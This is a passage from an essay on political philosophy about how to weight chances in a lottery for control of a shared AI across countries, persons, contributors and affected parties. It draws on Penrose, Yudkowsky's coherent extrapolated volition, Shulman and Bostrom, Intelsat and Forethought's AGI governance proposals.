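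Whether Penrose's argument applies to a draw depends on what the winning country does next. It might hold a majority vote on what to tell the AI, or draw one citizen and follow that person's wishes. The table gives a citizen's overall chance of casting the decisive vote or being drawn, in the large, middle and small countries in that order.

| Rule for choosing the country | It then holds a majority vote | It then draws one citizen |
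|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | 1.95%, 1.38%, 0.80% | 0.10%, 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Square roots | 1.54%, 1.54%, 1.54% | 0.08%, 0.11%, 0.19% |
| Equal countries | 1.09%, 1.54%, 2.66% | 0.06%, 0.11%, 0.33% |

So weighting countries by the square root of their population equalises citizens' influence if the winning country decides by vote. If it instead picks a citizen at random to decide, square-root weights give someone in the small country almost two and a half times the influence of someone in the large one. Equal influence then requires weighting countries by population.

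Even with a majority vote, the result depends heavily on the assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. Suppose instead that you think every level of support for a policy, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely. The chance that the other voters split evenly is then exactly 1/*n*, the same as your chance of being drawn from *n* citizens, so weighting by population again equalises influence. If each voter instead has a 55 per cent chance of voting yes, someone in the small country is about thirty times as likely to cast the decisive vote as someone in the large one. To equalise influence, the large country would then need about thirty times the small country's chance, although it has only six times as many people. If everyone in a country agrees, as in the first table, nobody's vote is decisive and there is no influence to equalise.

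*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* reports that some later studies have confirmed the special role of square roots, while others have qualified or disputed it. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* says that large jurisdictions are already underrepresented in bodies where every member has the same number of votes, such as the US Senate and the UN General Assembly.

The inequality that square roots correct is also small on Penrose's own assumptions. If there are two policies, you get your way whenever your vote is decisive and half the time otherwise. With population weights and a majority vote, people in the three countries would get their way 51.0, 50.7 and 50.4 per cent of the time. Correcting such a small difference seems a weak reason to adopt a rule that rewards countries for splitting, especially when the organiser could give everyone equal influence by drawing a person.

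### Leaving out your own name

Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal about advanced AI, also starts by treating persons as equals. It suggests that a very powerful AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky thought the AI's programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

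Yudkowsky argues from the advice you would give to people you distrust. Suppose al-Qaeda's programmers were about to build such an AI, and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future through their own mistakes. You couldn't persuade them to serve your values, so you would advise them to consult everybody. They would give you the same advice, since they couldn't persuade you to consult only Muslims. He therefore asks for a policy that you could recommend without mentioning your own name.

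This is a good argument against a larger share for the programmers, but it doesn't clearly favour persons over countries. Someone from the small country could recommend equal chances for all countries without naming any of them. We could ask people to ignore the size of their country as well, and to choose as if they were equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people. The chance that your own country wins is then

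0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46 per cent

under equal persons, compared with about 40 per cent under square roots and 33 per cent under equal countries. But giving control to the large country without a draw would raise it to 60 per cent. As with the policy of saving the greater number, this kind of reasoning supports proportional chances only against people who have already ruled out something better.

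Yudkowsky's proposal gives some wishes more force than others. He says that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes it as doing what everyone would predictably agree on, whereas a draw is for cases where people don't agree. A draw can still follow the proposal in including everybody and giving nobody extra weight for being wise. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes weighting people by wisdom or kindness, because it comes close to taking away other people's votes. He adds that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy.

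He also admits that including everyone isn't enough to protect them. If 80 per cent of humanity wanted one thing and 20 per cent another, he thinks the majority might vote to disenfranchise the rest. The danger is greater in a lottery, because a winner with one ticket could disenfranchise everyone else unless something limits what winners may do.

### Protecting small peoples

The best case for giving the small country more than 10 per cent is that its people are a lasting minority who could lose something particular to them, such as their language. Saunders encourages minorities to improve their chances by winning people over. But he notes that cultural groups may find it hard to persuade the mainstream, and it would be odd to expect the 900 others to adopt the small country's language. If there is only one draw, its people also get no later chance to win.

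A larger chance isn't a very good remedy, though. The small country loses 90 per cent of the time if persons have equal chances, 81 per cent if countries' chances are proportional to the square roots of their populations, and two times in three even if countries have equal chances. If its people fear that a winner would use the AI to suppress their language, they need a rule that no winner may do so. Saunders similarly suggests that courts should strike down unjust policies whoever votes for them. A rule against suppressing the language protects the small country in every draw, and it doesn't require giving its citizens extra influence. If countries had equal chances and the winning country then drew a citizen, each person in the small country would have six times the influence of someone in the large one.

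Giving countries equal chances also protects *states* rather than peoples. Suppose another people of 100 lives inside the large country. The people with its own state has a 1/3 chance, while the other has a 1/18 chance (1/3 × 1/6) if the large country picks a citizen at random, and no chance if it always follows its majority. If persons had equal chances instead, each people would have a 10 per cent chance.

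One could instead guarantee every people a minimum chance of, say, 15 per cent. The small country would gain five percentage points, and the other two would have about 57 and 28 per cent. But this too would reward splitting, since a people of 100 that split into two peoples of 50 would have 30 per cent between them.

Saunders thinks a permanent minority needs more than basic rights, because its members should also get their way sometimes. With a shared AI, the best way to arrange this may be to leave some decisions out of the draw. The small country could decide how the AI teaches its children and which language it uses there, whoever wins control of everything else. This would give the country more of what it wants than raising its chance of control by nine percentage points, and the others would lose little. It doesn't help with decisions that affect everybody, and for those the case for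 giving persons equal chances seems stronger.

### Who gets a ticket?

Equal chances for persons is a clear rule only if it specifies who counts. Suppose that children make up a fifth of the large country, three tenths of the middle one and half of the small one. If only adults get tickets, the chances change from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to about 65, 28 and 7. Excluding children therefore cuts the small country's chance by nearly a third, even though the decision is not about countries.

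Babies can't say what they want an AI to do, and Yudkowsky warns against simply extrapolating their wishes, since a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an ordinary adult. Parents could hold tickets for their children, but a single parent of three would then have four times the chance of winning of someone without children. Excluding children avoids this but ignores the people who will live with the AI longest. One compromise is to give older children their own tickets and protect younger ones by limiting what the winner can do.

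Tickets for future people would be even harder to justify. If a million people will live after the present 1,000, the living would have only a 0.1 per cent chance between them. Somebody alive now would have to guess what future people want, and so would in practice control nearly all the tickets. The winner's policy might also determine which future people exist. Yudkowsky thinks at least some key decisions rightly belong to the living, provided future generations can reconsider them. An organiser could make this possible by limiting how long a result lasts.

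Animals would also need someone else to hold their tickets. A chimpanzee has interests that an AI could harm, but no view about which policy it should follow, so giving the chimpanzee a ticket would in effect give its representative a second one. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees later, but a winner who doesn't care about chimpanzees would have no reason to include them. Like infants, animals need decent treatment most, and limits on the winner can provide that without giving them tickets.

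Some digital minds, by contrast, might have opinions and express them as well as anyone. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon and however they came to exist. A conscious computer copy of a human mind would therefore seem to deserve a ticket.

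But people could make such copies quickly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give political control to digital minds once they formed an enormous majority. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what becomes of "one person, one vote" in such a world. If someone in the small country makes 1,000 copies of herself, there are now 2,000 tickets. She and her copies hold 1,001 of them, so she has just over a 50 per cent chance of getting her way. Under equal chances for persons, countries could not gain by splitting because nobody could split a person, but copying removes that protection.

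Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. The woman and her 1,000 copies would then hold 1/1,001 of a ticket each, and the small country would still have a 10 per cent chance. This works well on the day she makes the copies, but after twenty years they may have different friends, jobs and opinions. It would then be hard to justify to one of them that she has a thousandth of her neighbour's influence because of how she was born, when we don't make human children share their parents' votes.

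Sharing also doesn't stop a firm from building a thousand new minds that aren't copies of anyone but all want what the firm wants. Shulman and Bostrom note that if people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit reproduction, perhaps through quotas or by requiring parents to put up money for their children's needs. An organiser could similarly admit a fixed number of new minds before each draw, or give tickets only to minds that existed before anyone proposed the draw. A cut-off date would be the simplest safeguard for a single draw, but it would be unfair to keep applying it to minds that have since lived independently for years.

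Shulman and Bostrom's compromise over resources doesn't solve this problem. They observe that if digital minds made the world vastly richer, humans could do very well with 0.01 per cent of its resources. But a 0.01 per cent chance of controlling a shared AI would be almost worthless to humans, because they would almost certainly lose. If digital minds ever greatly outnumber humans, humans would have the same reason as the small country to want limits on what any winner can do.

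## Should contribution or affectedness earn a larger chance?

If everyone has an equal chance of deciding what a shared AI does, a person's chance doesn't depend on whether they paid for it or how much they have to lose from it. People who built it may think they have earned a larger chance, and people whose lives it will change most may think they need one.

The countries in the earlier example have 600, 300 and 100 people. Suppose the small country is rich and contributed 60 per cent of the AI's cost, the middle country 30 per cent and the large one 10 per cent. Suppose also that each person in the small country has four times as much at stake as anyone elsewhere. The stakes add up to 600 + 300 + 400 = 1,300.

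| Basis for chances | Large country (600) | Middle country (300) | Small country (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal persons | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Contribution | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Stake | 46% | 23% | 31% |

If chances follow contributions, someone in the small country has 36 times the chance of someone in the large one.

### What counts as a contribution?

Contributions of money are easy to count, and computing power has a price, but labour is harder to measure. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' account of RLHF, someone who does twice as many comparisons already has twice the weight, but an hour of comparing responses isn't obviously worth the same as an hour of designing the system. Safety work is even harder to measure, because a team that finds a dangerous fault may delay the AI and seem to have set the project back.

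Even with perfect accounts, we couldn't always say how much each party contributed. Suppose one country supplies all the chips for an AI and another supplies all the money. The AI wouldn't exist if either country had withheld its share, so each can claim the whole AI as its contribution, and the two claims add up to 200 per cent.

### Desert, incentives and bargaining

Someone who did more of the work may deserve more of the reward, as Maria deserved a better chance than Tom of going home early. But going home early gives Maria no power over Tom, whereas controlling a shared AI gives power over other people. Paying for computers probably can't make anyone deserve that power. Contributors could receive money or cheap use of the AI instead. The argument that contributors deserve more is also weaker for countries, since the small country's present citizens may have inherited most of their wealth.

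A larger chance can also be an *incentive*. Like giving priority to Saunders's vaccine worker, reserving part of the draw for contributors might benefit everyone else, by making the project more likely to succeed. Suppose that reserving a share *s* raises its chance of success from *a* to *b*. Everyone else's chance of control improves overall only if

*b*(1 − *s*) > *a*.

If a fifth of the draw raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent, the others gain, because 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it raises it only to 60 per cent, they lose. (This treats a failed project as no better or worse than losing the draw. Someone who would rather have no AI than lose the draw would need more persuading.)

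The incentive argument justifies giving contributors only what they need to take part. It doesn't justify rewarding them for money they have already spent, unless someone promised them a share beforehand. It also depends on what the project lacks. Rewarding computing power encourages people to buy more chips, which may not help much if the project is short of people who can make the AI safe.

*Bargaining power* is different from contribution. If the small country could build an AI alone, it may refuse to join a draw that leaves it worse off than going alone. Suppose it thinks it would succeed 40 per cent of the time, and would have no control if it failed. It would then want at least a 40 per cent chance in the draw, however much it had contributed. The others might agree to a larger chance for it because of its bargaining power, but that doesn't make the agreement fair.

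### Votes for satellites

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, gave more power to members that contributed more. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested capital, paid for their use of the satellites and received returns on their investment. Their votes were based on their use, which they first estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the US share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

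The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that it would always keep a majority. On fourteen kinds of important decision, however, it needed support from members with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, 8.5 per cent was enough if there was no agreement after 60 days.

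The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they couldn't. Yet Forethought finds that the United States committed to sharing the project without much pressure from abroad. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled that. So a country that could build alone may still accept less control than it could take.

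The Europeans also got a promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the US share could not exceed 40 per cent, however much the US used the satellites. There was now an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside bodies in which a country's power depended on how much it used the satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity. The other founders (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking) share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for countries in good standing, which must not train rival models without permission, and the remaining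 23 per cent is for sale. Votes are allocated in proportion to equity, but companies and individuals who buy equity get a share of the profits and no votes. Major decisions, including the AI's basic aims, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

If all shares carried votes, the founders would have 67 per cent between them, just enough for a major decision. If only the founders' shares did, the United States would have 52/67 of the votes, or about 78 per cent, and could reach two thirds alone. The only check on it would then be the separate requirement that most founders agree.

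These shares also can't serve directly as chances in a draw. The United States would win every ordinary decision with 52 per cent of the votes, but it would lose nearly half the time in a draw where it held 52 per cent of the tickets. A country strong enough to insist on 52 per cent of the votes would probably demand a much larger share of the tickets.

Bargaining power also differs from contribution in this plan. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold chips, ban their citizens from working on US projects, or even go to war. Taiwan makes chips that nobody else can currently replace, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Forethought admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country deciding everything.

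### Past wealth and unwilling contributors

If chances follow contributions, wealthier countries are more likely to gain control, and control might then bring them more wealth. Suppose the small country wins the draw and its wealth doubles, while the other countries' wealth stays the same. If a later draw also follows wealth, the small country's chance rises from 60 per cent to 120/160, or 75 per cent. A second win would raise it to 86 per cent. The large country's chance would fall from 10 per cent to 6 and then to less than 4, although it had contributed no less than before. A cap like Intelsat's 40 per cent would prevent this, but chances would then no longer follow contributions.

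Contributions of data raise a different objection. Developers train language models on text by huge numbers of people, many of whom never agreed to its use. If only willing contributions count, those writers get nothing while the firm that collected their text gets tickets. If unwilling contributions count too, the most prolific writers get the largest chances in a project they might have refused to join. A ticket also seems a poor remedy for someone who objects to the use of their work and would rather have payment or an apology.

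The writers' position weakens the investors' case, because the investors can't claim the AI as entirely their own achievement. Nobody could trace and price every contribution of text, so it may be better to recognise them all by giving everyone some chance.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Because Intelsat's votes followed use, they also reflected how much each member depended on the satellites. Dependence is a separate reason for having a say. According to the *all-affected principle*, you should be able to influence a collective decision if it affects you (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024).

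That principle doesn't settle how much influence you should have. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". Your stake is the difference the decision makes to your interests, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give you one. On their view, people with no stake should have no power. They think this explains why towns run their own affairs and why nobody else may decide what you believe.

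Like Broome's theory of claims, this principle requires treating people in proportion to something that varies in strength, and it needs the same kind of ratio scale. But a stake isn't quite the same as a claim. The owner of a monopoly has a large stake in whether the government breaks it up, but may have no claim to keep it.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person. One worry is that rich people will have larger stakes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that a billionaire's investment may matter less to her life than a piece of land does to poor people whose traditional way of life depends on it. They would also give extra weight to the autonomy of people who have little of it, though they accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor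 people.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give priority to the worse off in their measure of stakes. Let *I*(*x*) be how well a person's interests fare under policy *x*, and let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as people become better off. The person's weight in a vote between *x* and *y* is the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). If *f* is the square root, a fall from 100 to 81 gets the same weight as a fall from 9 to 4. If everyone votes for the policy that is better for them, the weighted majority always chooses the policy with the higher total of *f*, because its supporters' total gain in *f* is larger than its opponents' total loss.

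Angell and Huseby object that this view gives two equally well-off people equal stakes even if the decision hardly affects one of them. That doesn't follow from the formula, which gives someone a weight close to zero if the two policies are almost the same for them. Their better objection is that people disagree about justice, so whoever chooses *f* settles part of that disagreement before anyone votes.

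The formula supports a weighted *majority*, which never lets the side with less at stake win. But stakes would also make a draw less costly. Take the earlier case of the woman who wants W while 99 other people want X. She would gain 1 from having W instead of X, and each of the others would lose 11, so weighting by stake reduces her chance from 1 per cent to 1 in 1,090. The expected loss compared with adopting X falls from about 10.9 to just under 1. In general, if the stakes on the two sides add up to *A* and *B*, with *A* larger, a draw weighted by stake loses on average

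*B*(*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*),

which is always less than *B*. This is the formula for a proportional lottery between two groups, with stakes in place of people. Weighting by stake therefore restores the limit on losses that disappears when one person can do great harm to the rest.

Weighting a random dictatorship by stakes works less well with more than two policies. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options, because someone may care a lot about one choice and hardly at all about another. A random dictatorship needs a single weight for each person. The obvious choice is the gap between the best and the worst policy for that person, but this rewards people for putting bad policies on the ballot. Suppose everyone has a stake of 1 in the choice between X and Y, so the small country has a 10 per cent chance. Someone then proposes V, which would suppress the small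 country's language. V can't win because nobody wants it, but it raises the stake of people in the small country to 4 and their country's chance to 31 per cent.

### Who is affected before anyone decides?

It can also be hard to say who has a stake at all. The political theorist Robert Goodin raised this problem in 2007, and Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains it with a choice between two options. The first would change only A's situation, and the second only B's. If people may take part only when the decision actually affects them, A alone should take part if the first option is chosen, and B alone if the second is, so we can't tell who should take part until the decision has been made.

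Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. Almost any resource could go to almost anyone, so he concluded that ideally we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything". Lagerspetz replies that the principle then can't show where one electorate should end and another begin, which is what attracted people to it.

This is less damaging for a shared AI, because if the AI affects nearly everybody, there may be no boundary to draw. The organiser can also list the policies first and count everyone whom any of them would affect. But the same problem arises in choosing the list. If none of the listed policies makes any difference to the small country, its people have no stake in the draw, even if a policy the organiser left out would have affected them greatly.

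Goodin didn't think it mattered if unaffected people voted too, because they would have no reason to favour either side and their votes should roughly cancel out. Lagerspetz doubts this, because people often vote on trivial interests or old prejudices. In a lottery, Goodin's argument fails even if the unaffected have no prejudices. Suppose 1,000 people have a stake in a decision and all want X, while a million others have no stake and choose between X and Y by tossing coins. X would win a majority vote about 84 per cent of the time. In a random dictatorship with equal weights, its chance would be only 50.05 per cent, because the person drawn would nearly always be someone who didn't care. The reason to leave out the unaffected is therefore much stronger in a lottery than in a vote.

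### Asking people what they have to lose

Goodin (2024) warns in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that if people were simply asked about their stakes, they would misrepresent them to get more weight. A random dictatorship is strategy-proof only if the weights are fixed beforehand. If they depend on reported stakes, claiming a larger stake raises a person's chance whatever other people claim.

If people in the large country also claimed stakes of 4, their country's chance would rise from 46 to 77 per cent, and the small country's would fall from 31 to 13. If the organiser capped claims at 4, everybody would claim 4, and the chances would return to 60, 30 and 10 per cent. An outside measure, such as how many of a country's hospitals use the AI, would be harder to fake. But a country could still increase its chance by making itself more dependent on the AI.

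Goodin and Tanasoca proposed giving everyone the same total voting power, to divide as they like among the decisions that affect them. This could work if there are many decisions. In an example from Angell and Huseby, three people each care greatly about a different decision, and on each decision the other two mildly want the opposite. Suppose each person has a stake of 4 in the decision they care most about and 1 in each of the others.

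| Procedure | Chance of winning the decision you care about most | Average value to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0% | 2 |
| Equal chances in each draw | 33% | 2.67 |
| Chances weighted by stake | 67% | 3.33 |
| Votes weighted by stake | 100% | 4 |

Now suppose the organiser draws a ticket for each decision, and each person has six tickets to divide among the three draws. Honest people would divide them 4, 1 and 1. If everyone is strategic and tickets can be split, each person does best by putting 4.8 tickets on the decision that matters most to them and 0.6 on each of the others. They still exaggerate, but only to a limited extent, and this helps all three because each now has an 80 per cent chance of winning the decision they care about most.

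Angell and Huseby object that this scheme equalises power for its own sake, when what matters is people's control over their own lives. The scheme also cannot give anyone a larger chance in a single draw for control of everything, because each person would put all six tickets on that draw.

### When everyone's whole life is at stake

The principle of stakes may itself require roughly equal chances. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is plausible in national elections. Goodin argues that one person, one vote makes sense when representatives decide so wide a range of matters that people's stakes roughly balance out. It makes less sense for a body with one purpose, such as a water board. In the example of three decisions, each person's stakes add up to 6, so everyone has an equal stake in a draw for control of all three.

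An AI that ran only the water supply would be like the water board, but one that affected everybody's work, health and safety would give them all a large common stake. Suppose this adds 10 to each person's original stake of 1, 1 or 4. The stakes become 11, 11 and 14, and the three countries' chances are about 58, 29 and 12 per cent. If it adds 100 instead, the chances are 59.8, 29.9 and 10.3 per cent, almost the same as under equal persons.

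But the AI could affect everyone's whole life and still affect some people more than others. If one of the policies would let the people of the small country die and leave everybody else comfortable, the people there would have far more to lose than the others, however much the AI changed the others' lives.

### An equal floor and a limited extra share

An organiser could divide most of the draw equally and let contribution and stakes decide the rest. Suppose 80 per cent of the draw goes equally to all 1,000 people, 10 per cent follows contributions, and 10 per cent follows the original stakes of 1, 1 and 4. The small country's chance is then

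0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 31 = 17 per cent.

The table compares this mixture with one based on Forethought's plan, which gives 10 per cent to countries in good standing. Half of that is split equally among them and half by population. The last row assumes that contributions decide the other 90 per cent.

| Mixture | Large country | Middle country | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% equal, 10% contribution, 10% stake | 54% | 29% | 17% |
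| 10% as in Forethought's plan, 90% contribution | 14% | 30% | 56% |

The second mixture barely differs from using contributions alone. It may even overstate what the plan offers non-members. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members, so non-members' share may bring them profits but no votes.

Under the first mixture, everyone has at least four fifths of the chance an equal lottery would give them, no matter how rich other people are or how much they exaggerate their stakes. Someone in the small country has slightly less than twice the chance of someone in the large one. Countries can't gain by splitting or merging, because their populations, contributions and stakes add up.

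The main argument for the floor is that people should be treated equally. Everyone has to live with the AI, and much of what they have at stake is the same. People's unpaid contributions of data also support the floor, as does the fact that they can't increase their share of it by exaggerating their stake.

Incentives and bargaining justify the share for contributors better than desert does, so it should be no larger than those two reasons require. It could go to safety researchers instead of investors if the researchers are harder to attract. The share for stakes, meant for people with something particular to lose, is probably the weakest part of the mixture, since it encourages people to exaggerate their stakes and gives those it is meant for only a slightly better chance. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about people's agency rather than their interests, and that we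 should ask what decision-makers may do instead of who is affected. On that view, the small country needs limits on what the winner may do more than it needs extra tickets.

A country that bargains hard may reject the mixture. If the small country expects a 40 per cent chance of control by building an AI alone, it won't join for a 17 per cent chance. If the organiser drops the share for stakes and lets a fraction *c* of the draw follow contributions, the small country's chance is 10 + 50*c* per cent. To match 40 per cent, *c* must be at least 0.6, which leaves at most 40 per cent of the draw for the equal floor.

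The others could offer the small country money or computer chips instead of lottery tickets. They could also offer it more control at first and less later, as Intelsat's members did with the United States. But the Europeans could rely on a second negotiation because the United States couldn't use satellites to avoid one, whereas whoever first controls a powerful AI might never have to renegotiate.
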